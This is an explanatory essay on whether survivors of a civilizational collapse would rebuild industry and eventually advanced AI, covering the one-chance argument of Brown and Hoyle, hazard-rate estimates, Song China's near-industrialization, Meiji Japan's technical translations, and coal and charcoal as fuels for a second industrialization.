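# Whether a civilization recovering from collapse would rebuild to advanced AI

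## Whether collapse delays advanced AI or prevents it

A nuclear war, a pandemic or another catastrophe could destroy industrial civilization and still leave many people alive. Their descendants might rebuild industry and go on to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or they might never get that far. The geochemist Harrison Brown, in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954), and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), both held that industry could arise only once on Earth, because the first industrial civilization would use up the fuels and ores that a second one needed. But most recent writers on existential risk (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) expect survivors to recover.

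### The one-chance argument

Brown argued that a highly mechanized society could not have developed without rich, easily reached deposits. Our ancestors could find copper crystals and pieces of coal on the surface, mine iron easily and reach oil by shallow drilling. By the 1950s miners were following seams ever deeper, oil wells ran down thousands of feet, many of them under the sea bed, and refiners were extracting metals from very poor ores. Only a highly mechanized society can do these things, so survivors would need machines to get the materials to make machines. Brown concluded that if machine civilization stopped once the easy deposits had gone, it would "probably never again come into existence".

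In Brown's account of what would follow, starvation and disease would first cut the population far below what farming could support. The population would then climb very slowly to a ceiling of about 5 billion, nearly double the number of people alive when Brown wrote. Life would resemble that in most of China in the 1950s, or in Europe in the early eighteenth century. People would get their energy from wood and falling water, keep some knowledge of public health, and do without antibiotics, vaccines or large industries. Metals would be so scarce that electricity could not spread. The survivors would recover their population and their farms but advance no further.

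Ten years later, Hoyle made a much stronger claim. His book grew out of three lectures at the University of Washington in 1964, according to a review by Joel N. Franklin, a professor of applied science at Caltech. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, Hoyle responded to the idea that another species would take over if humans failed. He argued that with the coal, oil and high-grade ores gone, no species "however competent" could climb from primitive conditions to high technology. He called this "a one-shot affair" and said that every other planetary system would also get one chance.

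Hoyle's version omits Brown's "probably" and his reasoning about deep mines and the machines they need, leaving only a list of missing materials. Franklin admired Hoyle's honesty but found the book speculative and sometimes superficial, which seems fair to this passage. Brown's argument is the better one to test. He wrote in 1954 that the world was still approaching the point of no return. His argument therefore depends on how much easily mined coal and ore is left at the time of the collapse, and on whether substitutes would work, such as charcoal for coal or metal from abandoned buildings for ore.

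### What counts as collapse and recovery

Collapse here means a global loss of the ability to make most industrial technology, lasting longer than a few years. A disaster such as a winter-long power failure across one continent would not count, because it would be neither global nor long enough. Brown wrote of machine civilization ceasing to function and Hoyle of a species failing, but both phrases are too vague to check against a particular case.

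Collapses differ in depth. In the mildest, some factories, mines and power stations still run, or could run again with repairs. A deeper collapse takes society down to pre-industrial farming, the case Brown described. In the deepest, people lose farming as well and live by hunting and gathering.

Recovery means regaining an earlier level of technology, so the term is vague unless that level is stated. Hunter-gatherers who took up farming again would have recovered to the level of an ancient village but would still be very far from building a computer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, ask for the same care in measuring collapse itself. They set no numerical threshold, but write that anyone assessing a collapse has to name the functions that society has lost, measure the loss and specify how much restoration would be enough. They add that recovery need not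 recreate today's institutions or technologies. A comfortable and stable society with eighteenth-century tools might therefore count as recovered by some reasonable standard without ever building the chips that advanced AI needs.

According to *How long until recovery after collapse*, part of a continuing literature review on societal collapse, recovery time depends on how complex the society was to begin with, how much it lost and what level it is trying to regain. The review divides the path to industry into three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, from there to a developed pre-industrial society, and from that to industry. People who fell back to hunting and gathering would have to repeat all three, while people who fell back only to pre-industrial farming would have to repeat just the last. Historians have only one original example of that last transition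 to learn from.

### Unrecovered collapse as an existential risk

A collapse is unrecoverable if people survive it but never regain their earlier level of development. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, classes this outcome with extinction. It calls a sudden extinction a "bang" and uses "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but technological development stops permanently, such as one in which a primitive society never returns to present levels.

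Bostrom's first suggested cause of a crunch is close to Brown's: a cataclysm destroys our technology after we have used up the most easily exploited coal, oil and minerals. But Bostrom wrote only that it "may not be possible" to climb back, and added in brackets that surviving information about our technology could make a rebirth easier. Survivors would know that electric motors and computers are possible, which nobody knew in the eighteenth century, and they might have examples to take apart. This help is called the demonstration effect. It is limited because people cannot learn tacit knowledge from a machine that no longer works. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another and find hard to write down.

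Another of Bostrom's causes is a world government, or some other very stable social order, that might stop technological progress and keep it stopped. A society could in principle have the coal, copper and textbooks it needed to advance and still not do so. Bostrom pointed out that progress has stood still or reversed in many places for long periods, and that it may be less inevitable than it looks.

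Overall, Bostrom judged a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers to keep the possibility in mind without letting it dominate their thinking. Later work has kept the category. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, uses Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts irrecoverable collapse in the second group but sets it aside because the review covers only extinction.

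These definitions depend mainly on the word "permanent," and permanence is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove it. A world still without industry a thousand years after a collapse might re-industrialize in the following century. A low estimated chance of recovery does not show that the collapse is irreversible either, because an estimate describes our uncertainty and not the outcome. Someone who claims permanence has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach. Brown offered such an explanation, so the argument is still worth checking seventy years later.

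### The links between survival and advanced AI

Several things have to be in place before survivors' descendants could build advanced AI:

- Population. Enough people have to survive and raise children to support specialists who do not grow food.
- Farming. People need a food surplus, and so they need crops, soil and a climate that allow one.
- Industry. Re-industrialization is a second transition from farming to machine industry, and it takes fuel, metal, skills and some reason to bother. Brown and Hoyle put the break here.
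- Electricity. Generators and wires require metal in quantity, which Brown thought survivors would lack.
- Chips. Computer processors are among the hardest things that people make, and their makers rely heavily on tacit knowledge.
- Algorithms. These are the procedures by which AI systems learn and work. Researchers would have to find surviving accounts of them or invent them again.
- The decision to build. A society able to make advanced AI also has to choose to make it, or at least fail to stop those who want to.

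The depth of the collapse determines what people would have to rebuild first. If industry is only damaged, they might need to restore just chip-making and its power supply. After a fall to pre-industrial farming, they would have to start by rebuilding industry, and after a fall to hunting and gathering, even the recovery of population and farming is uncertain. In every case, people would also have to decide whether to build advanced AI.

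Each link in this chain can add to the delay and reduce the chance that the whole chain is ever completed. Suppose each of the seven links had a 95% chance of eventually being in place, given that the earlier ones were. The chance of getting all seven would be 0.95^7, or about 70%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that someone can be optimistic about each link and still see a fair chance of failure overall.

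For collapse to prevent advanced AI, though, a single obstacle would have to last until humanity goes extinct, which could be a very long time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year. This is a hazard rate, the yearly chance of an event that has not happened yet. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years is only about 1%.

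Suppose a society has a constant yearly chance *r* of repairing a broken link and a constant yearly chance *h* of extinction. The chance that the repair comes first is *r* / (*r* + *h*). If *h* is 1 in 870,000 and *r* is 1 in 10,000, an average wait of 10,000 years, the repair comes first about 99% of the time. If *r* is 1 in a million, the figure falls to about 47%. Prevention becomes likely only when the expected wait is about as long as the species' expected remaining lifetime.

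The formula also shows where Brown and Hoyle disagree with most later writers. The optimists need *r* only to be above zero, even if it is small, because recovery then becomes likely given enough time. Hoyle claims that *r* is exactly zero once the coal and ores have gone, so no amount of waiting helps. Brown makes nearly the same claim, but says only that it is probably true.

The value of *h* is less certain than it looks. Baum, as cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, warns that the historical estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilization. It also leaves out human-made dangers. The estimate probably fits hunter-gatherers, who live much as most of the genus has lived, better than it would fit a partly recovered society that still had old weapons. A higher *h* would give people less time to fix whatever is broken.

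### What a delay does to a forecast

Sienicki and Sienicki observe that avoiding extinction during a fixed period differs from avoiding eventual extinction, and that neither probability means much without a stated time span. Forecasts of advanced AI also need a stated time span, because a collapse would affect the probability of "advanced AI by 2150" very differently from that of "advanced AI ever".

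A forecaster might think that advanced AI is practically certain by 2150 if civilization doesn't collapse, but that there is a 10% chance of a collapse first, which would delay it by 500 years. The chance of advanced AI by 2150 is then 90%, 10 points lower than it would be with no risk of collapse. The chance that it is ever built falls by less than 0.01 points, because the risk of extinction during the extra 500 years is only about 0.06% at the natural hazard rate above, and the delay has only a 10% chance of happening.

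The picture changes if some collapses are unrecoverable:

| Chance that a collapse, if it happens, is permanent | Advanced AI by 2150 | Advanced AI ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 100%, as Hoyle held | 90% | 90% |

The middle column has the same value in every row, so a forecaster concerned only with 2150 can ignore the dispute over Brown and Hoyle and need only estimate how likely a deep collapse is. The dispute can change the undated forecast by up to 10 percentage points, which is the full chance of collapse.

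The collapse lowers a forecast by a tenth of its original value, so someone who gave advanced AI a 60% chance by 2150 without a collapse would lose 6 percentage points. The forecast's date matters just as much. If a collapse before 2150 caused a 500-year delay, the delay would be over by 2650, and nearly all of the 10-point loss would disappear from a forecast for 2700.

The depth of a collapse affects forecasts of advanced AI by determining how long the delay lasts. If a collapse in the 2040s damaged industry without destroying it and set development back thirty years, it might only slightly lower the probability of advanced AI by 2150. A fall to hunting and gathering in the same decade would almost certainly rule out advanced AI by that date.

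All of this assumes that the collapse happens before anyone builds advanced AI. If it happened afterwards, advanced AI would already have existed, and the open question would be whether people would build it again.

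## Song China and Britain: would an industrial revolution happen again?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but machine industry spread from a single country, Britain, in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The conditions for an industrial revolution may be rare. If so, a society that had fallen to pre-industrial farming (the depth of collapse that most of the evidence here concerns) might farm for a very long time before those conditions recurred.

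### A single origin is weak evidence

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in a draft on recovery from collapse written in 2019 and 2020, explained why the records of farming and industrialization are hard to compare. Early farming regions were too isolated to share ideas and technology easily, so several developed farming independently. By the eighteenth century, goods and ideas crossed the world. Other countries copied Britain's steam engines and cotton mills, so any that might have industrialized independently had no chance to do so.

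Suppose, for illustration, that five regions would each take 5,000 years on average to industrialize without help. The first success then comes after about 1,000 years on average. If the new methods take a century to reach the other four regions, the chance that at least one of them industrializes independently in that time is about 8%, so 92% of such histories contain just one industrial revolution. If the average wait per region is instead 50,000 years, the figure rises to 99%. Observing only one industrial revolution therefore gives little evidence about which average is right. If the regions stayed out of contact for 5,000 years after the first success, as early farmers might have, a second region would industrialize independently 98% of the time under the 5,000-year average.

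The length of the wait is more informative, and Rodriguez uses it to guess at an average of 10,000 years. But it is still only one observation. The record for farming also has a weakness, because every independent start came after the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that crops needed a stable, mild climate. If so, people who had fallen back to hunting and gathering could expect to farm again only if the climate was still stable and mild.

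Historians can learn little from Britain's industrial revolution itself, so they look for near misses. *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone, 2002) argues that spurts of growth were common before modern times, with population, living standards, towns and technology all advancing together. Medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China each had one. Rodriguez adds the Roman Empire, but the best candidate for a near miss is China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127).

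### How much iron Song China made

Rodriguez, following the economic historian Eric Jones, writes that the Northern Song had printing with type, blast furnaces, mechanical water clocks, the magnetic compass, water-powered textile machinery, and ships that carried 200 to 600 tons of freight. Historians have argued most about its iron industry.

Hartwell (1966), in *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise*, compared China's development between about 750 and 1100 with Europe's between the Crusades and the French Revolution. His best-known figure is an output of 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, which *Song Dynasty China*, a teaching page from Columbia University's Asia for Educators, still gives without comment. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, explains that the surviving records list only about 3,300 tonnes, delivered to the state. Hartwell took this to be a 10%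 tax on one of several parts of the industry and scaled up from there. Wagner calls the method "seriously flawed" but finds the total, about 1.2 kg per person, credible.

According to *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018), the historian Liu Sen added up the iron that the government used for coins and other purposes and got about 13,500 tons. *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127* (Deng, 2013) mentions another estimate of about 70,000 tonnes and reports that Wagner later judged Hartwell's figure to be of the right general size. It also notes that producers handed over a fifth of their output under one state scheme. If the recorded deliveries were that fifth, the total would be about 17,000 tonnes. Liu's sum is probably too low because it seems to leave out privately bought ploughs, pans and nails, but nobody has found evidence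 that would justify Hartwell's multiplier. The true figure could be almost anywhere between Liu's and Hartwell's.

The dispute over iron output has little effect on estimates of the Song economy, because iron was a tiny part of it. In Broadberry and colleagues' reconstruction of Chinese national income, a 10% error in iron output changes the Song total by 0.02%. At that rate, even Hartwell's figure would add only about 2%. They also find that output and population both grew by 0.87% a year, so income per person stayed high but had no upward trend. This lack of growth is stronger evidence against an interrupted industrial revolution than any iron tonnage, because Britain's revolution eventually brought sustained growth in income per person. However, the Song farmland figures are rough, and an ordinary error in them would change total output by about 14%.

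### Coal, coke and spinning machines

When wood ran short in the eleventh century, some Song ironmasters turned to coal, anticipating one of Britain's most important steps. Wagner cites a poem by Su Shi about a coal mine found near Xuzhou in 1079, which mentions a stinking blast furnace and glowing metal. Iron objects from the period often contain a lot of sulphur, which coal would have introduced. Three cast-iron pieces from the Song and the following Yuan dynasty also have radiocarbon dates that are far too old, at 11,540 to 13,840 years. Iron takes up carbon from its fuel, and coal is so old that it has no radiocarbon left, so a mixture of coal and charcoal makes the iron appear older than it is. Two Chinese researchers calculated that the mixture was seven parts coal to three parts charcoal. Some of the coal's carbon might have got in later, when founders remelted the iron for casting,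 but Wagner thinks the big blast furnaces very likely burned coal too.

The difficulty was sulphur, since even 0.1% makes wrought iron almost unusable. A second article, *Chinese blast furnaces from the 10th to the 14th century* (Wagner, 2003), compares the Song furnaces with Abraham Darby's at Coalbrookdale in England, where Darby smelted iron with coke from 1709. Coke is coal that has been heated to drive off tar and gas, and it needs a hotter furnace and a stronger blast of air than charcoal. Darby sold cast-iron pots because cast iron tolerates sulphur better. Adding more limestone removes sulphur by carrying it off in the slag, but it also makes the slag harder to melt, so the furnace has to be hotter still. Ironmasters could make wrought iron from Coalbrookdale's metal only after the works installed a steam engine to increase the water power behind the blast.

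Song furnaces had light waterwheels or hand-worked bellows. Wagner doubts that the furnaces ever got hot enough, but calls this a guess until someone analyses the slag. If Wagner is right, Song ironmasters got about as far as Darby had in 1709 but lacked the engine that took Britain further. A society recovering from collapse could learn about limestone from one line in a chemistry book, but it would still have to build a powerful blower.

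China's textile machines also came close. An agricultural treatise that Wang Zhen wrote in 1313, after the Song had fallen, describes a water-driven machine with 32 spindles for twisting ramie, a plant with long fibres. Cotton fibres are short, and a spinner has to draw them out before twisting them. Richard Arkwright's water frame, a British cotton-spinning machine of the 1760s, did this with rollers, and an early version turned 96 spindles. A diagram could easily convey the idea of rollers, but making them accurately was harder. World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution* quotes the economic historian Robert Allen's view that the water frame depended on watchmakers, whose trade was centred in Lancashire, where the cotton mills grew rapidly.

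### Why Song growth stopped

Conquest is the simplest explanation for the end of Song China's growth, but ironmaking survived it. If war alone was responsible, another society with better luck might have kept growing. In 1078 two neighbouring northern prefectures supplied more than three-quarters of the iron delivered to the state, and in 1127 the Jurchens, invaders from the north-east, took the whole region. Yet Wagner describes more than 50 smelting sites in Jurchen territory in the twelfth century, and a works near Anyang that probably ran from the Song until the Ming dynasty (1368–1644).

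Deng argues almost the opposite, that the threat from the north drove the growth. The Song state bought peace with silk and silver, and came to owe over a million taels of silver a year when its mines produced about 200,000. It had also lost the Silk Road. So it taxed commerce at half the rate for farming, built seagoing ships and opened new trade routes. Wen similarly argues in *Why Was China Trapped in an Agrarian Society?* that China turned to towns and trade when it lost farmland to invaders, and went back to farming when it had more land per person again. If Deng and Wen are right, a peaceful farming society with plenty of land, which survivors of a collapse might have, would have little reason to develop as the Song did.

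The historian Mark Elvin's explanation is the high-level equilibrium trap. Better farming supported a larger population, which left less land per person. Labour became cheap, so labour-saving machines brought little gain. As *The High-level Equilibrium Trap* explains, Elvin thought technology kept advancing, but only just fast enough to keep up with population growth and shrinking resources. The timing is a problem for this account of the Song. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that farmland per person fell from a peak of about nine mu (0.6 hectares) under the Northern Song to three under the late Qing, but much of the fall came after 1690.

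Some historians doubt that China's economic growth stopped sharply. *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?* rejects the idea of a downturn after the Song, and *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate* gives Wagner's judgement that China had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until about 1700. Their doubt is reasonable if income per person was flat even at the Song peak, because the economy would then have been growing without making people richer.

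The Song case is mildly encouraging. People in China smelted iron with coal and drove textile machines with water centuries before Arkwright, with no British example to follow, so those inventions were probably not flukes. It may be rare, though, for such inventions to improve one another, as engines and ironmaking did in Britain.

### Three explanations of Britain

Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain mechanized because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel saved money there but would have lost money in most other places. Early steam engines wasted so much coal that they were worth running mainly at coal mines. Engineers improved them there for decades, until they were worth running even where fuel was expensive. Rodriguez, setting out this kind of explanation, traces part of the high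 wages to the Black Death, which killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans and left more for each survivor. Other historians have questioned whether British wages were that high. Judy Stephenson, for instance, argued that London building records overstate what workers took home because they include the contractors' cut.

A collapse that killed most people could make labour scarce and expensive in the same way. Fuel would not be cheap, but survivors with books could skip the wasteful early engines and start with a later, efficient design. On Allen's account, they would have reason to rebuild industry quickly, because if the population recovered long before industry did, labour would be cheap again and engines might cost more than they saved.

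The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the Industrial Revolution to a culture of useful knowledge. Enlightenment writers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe wrote down how engineers and craftsmen worked, which made it easy for other people to learn their methods and improve on them. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, similarly contrasts Song China, whose growth was slow and not based on science, with England, whose growth was based on science. If Mokyr is right, a society with surviving libraries would start well ahead of eighteenth-century Britain, provided the survivors' descendants could read the books and wanted to experiment with what was in them. *How long until recovery after collapse* suggests that ruins might inspire people to rebuild or might discourage them from trying. The same review points out that some inventions come late only because nobody has thought of them,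 such as the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did.

Kenneth Pomeranz's explanation is the bleakest for survivors. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argued that the richest parts of China and Europe were much alike until about 1800, and that both were running short of land for food, fibre and fuel. In his account, Britain escaped because it had coal near its workshops and got cotton, sugar and timber from colonies in the Americas. China's main coalfields were far from its richest region, the Yangzi delta. Broadberry and colleagues find that China had already fallen behind by the early eighteenth century, and they report that Pomeranz has since accepted a date between 1700 and 1750. The earlier date makes it harder for coal and colonies to explain the whole gap, but Britain could still have run out of land and fuel without them.

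Survivors could do without colonies for a while, because a depopulated world would have land to spare. Replacing coal would be much harder. Scrap iron would help a little, since remelting it takes far less fuel than smelting ore in a blast furnace, as Wagner notes. Whether charcoal could supply the rest depends on industry's fuel needs.

All three explanations concern a country that had no earlier example to follow. Survivors would have one, so they would be more like the countries that industrialized after Britain.

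### Copying with and without trade

Meiji Japan (1868–1912) is the best-studied case. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein used it to test Mokyr's idea in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025). They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese did not have words for many of the new machines, so the government produced a technical dictionary and paid for translations. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

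Japan's exports shifted towards manufactures soon afterwards. In 1883, a quarter of a century after Japan opened to free trade, 80% of its exports were still primary products. By 1896 the share of manufactures had tripled, to around 60%. To test whether the books were responsible, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could gain from the new technology by measuring how closely the wording of its technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations, and on average not in places that lacked such books.

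This is good evidence that written knowledge speeds up copying technology, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for survivors of a collapse, because Japanese readers could also buy what they read about. The Osaka Spinning Company, which opened in 1883, ran on machines from Platt Brothers of Oldham in England. Japan could also hire foreign engineers and sell its cloth abroad.

Trade was not enough without the knowledge. China traded with the same industrial countries as Japan, and *A Proto-Developmental State?* describes how Qing officials used customs revenue between 1861 and 1893 to back a steamship line and coal and iron mines. But China had few technical books in Chinese, and it did not industrialize as Japan did. A country with the books but no industrial trading partners would tell us more about survivors, though history has no full example. The nearest may be Saga, a domain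 in southern Japan that built a furnace for casting cannon in 1850, when Japan was still largely closed. Its metalworkers used a Dutch manual, had no foreign engineer, and needed many attempts to make usable guns. But Saga was making only one product, and an industrial economy needs thousands that depend on one another.

South Korea and China copied even faster in the twentieth century, with more help. Juhász and colleagues note that policymakers in both countries who had studied in Japan adopted its policy of making technical knowledge available in the local language. South Korea also built its first big steelworks, at Pohang, with Japanese money and engineers. In China, the share of workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in roughly 50 years. *How long until recovery after collapse* attributes that speed to technology and knowledge from industrial countries, and expects survivors,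 who would lack this help, to take something like the original 500 years.

A 500-year minimum seems too pessimistic if books and examples survive, because it assumes survivors would have none of the help China had. They would have no working machines to buy and no foreign customers, loans or experienced teachers, but they might keep the designs, and they would know which ideas work. No study separates how much each of these contributed to China's speed, so we can say only that 50 years looks out of reach after a global collapse and that recovery could take less than 500. Only the first region to re-industrialize would face the full delay, since its neighbours could then buy its machines, as Japan bought Britain's. If a milder collapse left one region's industry working, no region would have to re-industrialize without outside help.

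The late industrializers also had access to fossil fuels, which books cannot replace. Japan and China had large coalfields, and South Korea could import the coal and oil it lacked.

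## Wyoming coal and Brazilian charcoal: fuel for a second industrialization

Survivors could learn from books how to build a steam engine, but they would still need fuel for it. A great deal of fossil fuel is still left, although Brown and Hoyle expected the first industrial civilization to use it up. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead reports estimates of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon in the remaining recoverable fossil fuels. Burning fossil fuels and making cement released only about 0.43 trillion tonnes between 1750 and 2017.

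The fuel argument is about access, so these totals do not refute it. People who had fallen to pre-industrial farming would have picks, baskets, horses and perhaps a crude pump, and could not reach coal half a kilometre down. According to Building the World, a University of Massachusetts Boston blog, people in England first dug coal from shallow pits and lifted it out in baskets. Later they sank mines to about 50 metres, and they went deeper once Thomas Newcomen's steam engine could pump out the water. If the shallow coal is all gone, survivors could not start that sequence. Halstead's total does little to answer this problem, since burning all of that coal would take much better mining technology than we have now.

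The argument against a second industrialization is that industry needs large amounts of heat, only fossil fuels can provide enough, and people with simple tools could no longer reach them. However, a mine in Wyoming still has a lot of accessible coal, and Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal instead of coal.

Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to find much oil but that coal was "a very different matter". He thinks people could still reach plenty of it by open-cast mining (digging from the surface instead of tunnelling), and mentions China and Russia. Britain industrialized on coal long before anyone drilled for oil in quantity, so losing oil would hurt transport and the chemical industry but would not stop an industrial revolution from starting.

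### The coal left in Wyoming

Rodriguez's example of accessible coal is the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. It produced about 100 million tons in 2018, which Rodriguez says is double Britain's entire output in 1850. Rodriguez argues that survivors could extract the coal without particularly advanced technology because this is a surface mine.

Output has fallen by about a third since then. The owner's web page, Peabody's *North Antelope Rochelle Mine*, gives 65 million short tons (about 59 million tonnes) for 2025 and reserves of 1.23 billion short tons (about 1.1 billion tonnes). Mining Weekly's *North Antelope Rochelle mine, US* puts the coal's heat content at 8,800 British thermal units a pound, or about 20 megajoules per kilogram, while good British coal has nearer 28. Measured by heat, this one mine's 2025 output equalled about 43 million tonnes of British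 coal, a little less than all of Britain mined in 1850 on Rodriguez's figure.

At the 2025 rate, the mine's remaining reserves would last about 19 years. They have nearly halved since the end of 2012, when they were 2.36 billion tons. (Reserves include only coal that a company can mine legally and at a profit, so the basin holds more.) A society just starting to industrialize would use far less. Britain mined roughly 3 million tonnes a year in about 1700, and the remaining reserve could supply the same amount of heat each year for more than 250 years. How much of it would be left for survivors depends heavily on whether the collapse comes in 2030 or 2060.

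It is less clear that survivors could get the coal out. The mine has about 1,125 employees, so each accounts for some 52,000 tonnes a year, around 200 times what a British miner raised in the mid-nineteenth century. Mining Weekly reported in 2012 that the mine ran three draglines (enormous cranes that scrape away earth with a bucket on cables) and five fleets of trucks and power shovels around the clock, all year. The seam then lay between 15 and 107 metres down. Mining Data Online puts the remaining coal in the leased area at 55 to 140 metres, which suggests that the shallowest part has already been mined.

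Surface mining coal under 55 metres of earth and soft rock makes sense with draglines but not with shovels. To uncover one hectare of coal in a new pit with walls sloping at 45 degrees, a thousand people with shovels and barrows would have to move about 1.4 million cubic metres. If each of them moved two cubic metres a day for 300 days a year, the job would take just over two years. The seam averages about 24 metres thick, so they would reach some 300,000 tonnes of coal, after more than two person-days of digging per tonne. A woodcutter could probably fell and stack enough wood to provide the same heat in less time.

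Shafts would work better. British miners got down to about 50 metres before they had steam engines, and the shallowest coal here is only slightly deeper. A seam this thick could supply one shaft for decades, even if the miners left most of the coal standing to hold up the roof. With a steam pump they could go deeper, fuelling it with coal at the pithead, where coal costs least. In the first few years, survivors might get some use from the old pits, which would have coal exposed at the bottom. Their great-grandchildren probably could not, because pits tend to flood when the pumps stop, the walls slump, and this kind of coal can catch fire by itself in air.

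Transport is another difficulty. The mine is in dry grassland 65 miles south of the town of Gillette, and its coal leaves by rail. Britain could send coal by sea, river and canal for far less than it cost to cart it. Survivors might run horse-drawn wagons on the old railway embankments, but they would have to want coal very badly to settle this cold plain for it, or to haul it several hundred miles to better farmland.

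Peabody also classes the coal as thermal, meaning power stations burn it. It does not fuse into coke when heated, so it could fire boilers and brick kilns but could not replace coke in a blast furnace. A society with only Wyoming's coal would need another fuel to smelt iron.

Rodriguez is right that people have not used up the accessible coal, and one mine is enough to show that Hoyle's premise is not yet true. But today's surface mines are accessible to people with today's machines. Survivors would do best with coal that is shallow, makes good coke and lies near water and farmland, which earlier miners had most reason to dig first. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of that coal remains.

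### Buying a coal mine in order to close it

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that an important reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon is that survivors of a collapse would need them. Burning less would also leave survivors a better climate for farming. At an effective altruism conference, he proposed buying a coal mine and leaving the coal in the ground.

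Halstead's *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022) describes about 50 hours of research into the idea and argues mostly against it. The economist Alex Tabarrok had pointed to a mine on sale for $7.8 million. Halstead found that a buyer would also have to restore the land and compensate the owner for lost royalties, bringing the total to more than $100 million. A 20-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle would cost more than $6 billion. The law is a bigger obstacle. Much of the coal in the western United States belongs to the federal government, which takes back a lease if the holder does not mine. State governments own the coal in Australia, and Halstead thought it very unlikely that any of them would grant a lease to an environmentalist.

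Halstead also doubted that closing an American mine would save much coal, since demand was falling and much of the coal might stay in the ground anyway. That looks less certain now, because Peabody (2026) reports that its American power-station coal business sold more in 2025, partly to meet demand for electricity from AI and data centres. One good year does not reverse a long decline, but it shows that a forecast of falling demand is weak evidence that a particular seam will stay unmined.

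A commenter who appeared to know the coal trade objected that Halstead had priced working mines, and that deposits nobody can mine at a profit cost much less, perhaps $10 million to $100 million for a billion tonnes. Halstead replied that nobody was likely to mine those deposits anyway. Unprofitable coal is also often too deep or remote for survivors to use.

Another commenter estimated what the coal would be worth to humanity's future. They assumed a 2% chance of collapse over the relevant period and a 5% chance that industry would never recover afterwards, for a combined risk of 1 in 1,000. They guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would cut that risk by a twentieth, and that keeping an extra 1% of the world's coal there would cost about $500 billion. On the same assumptions, government research into clean energy would do about 20 times as much good per dollar.

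The commenter did not explain the 5%, which covers every reason that industry might fail to recover, including lost skills and a ruined climate. They evidently did not think fuel was the main reason, because with these numbers doubling the supply only lowers the 5% to 4.75%. Someone who agreed with Brown would choose much higher figures, but this would not change the ranking, because research and mine-buying both help by leaving fuel in the ground, so valuing that fuel more highly raises the value of both equally.

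The calculation understates MacAskill's case because it treats all coal alike, when survivors would need coal that is easy to mine. If clean energy reduces demand, the most expensive mines should close first, and many of those are deep. Cheap surface mines would be among the last to close. Clean-energy research could therefore save a lot of coal that survivors could never reach, while a buyer could choose a shallow seam beside a river. A third commenter suggested buying coal that companies had already mined and storing it near water, and *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* (2022) took up a similar idea. A stockpile would avoid the leasing laws and could go wherever survivors were likely to farm, but it would have to last for generations without catching fire or being sold when prices rose.

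### How Brazil makes iron with charcoal

If the coal is out of reach, survivors could burn wood. Dartnell took this possibility seriously in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), which MacAskill later called the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of. Dartnell's main example is Brazil, where companies turn fast-growing eucalyptus into charcoal and use it to smelt iron (Lall, 2015, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*). Coke-fired works make most of Brazil's steel, but the charcoal furnaces produce several million tonnes of iron a year, more than Britain made in 1850.

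To make charcoal, workers heat wood in a kiln with very little air. Water, tar and gas escape, leaving a light, brittle fuel that is mostly carbon. Workers load the charcoal into the top of a blast furnace with iron ore and a little limestone, and blow hot air in near the bottom. The charcoal burns to carbon monoxide, which removes oxygen from the ore. The iron melts, takes up some carbon and runs to the bottom as pig iron, which workers can cast or refine into steel.

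A coke furnace works in the same way, and in some respects charcoal is the better fuel. It contains almost no sulphur, so it avoids the trouble that Song ironmasters and Abraham Darby had with coal. But charcoal is weaker than coke. The fuel in a blast furnace has to carry the weight of everything above it while leaving gaps for the gas to rise, and in a very tall furnace charcoal would crumble and block them. The largest coke furnaces can make more than 10,000 tonnes of iron a day, while a charcoal furnace typically makes a few hundred. Survivors would not need larger furnaces for a long time, since an average British furnace in 1850 made only about 15 tonnes a day.

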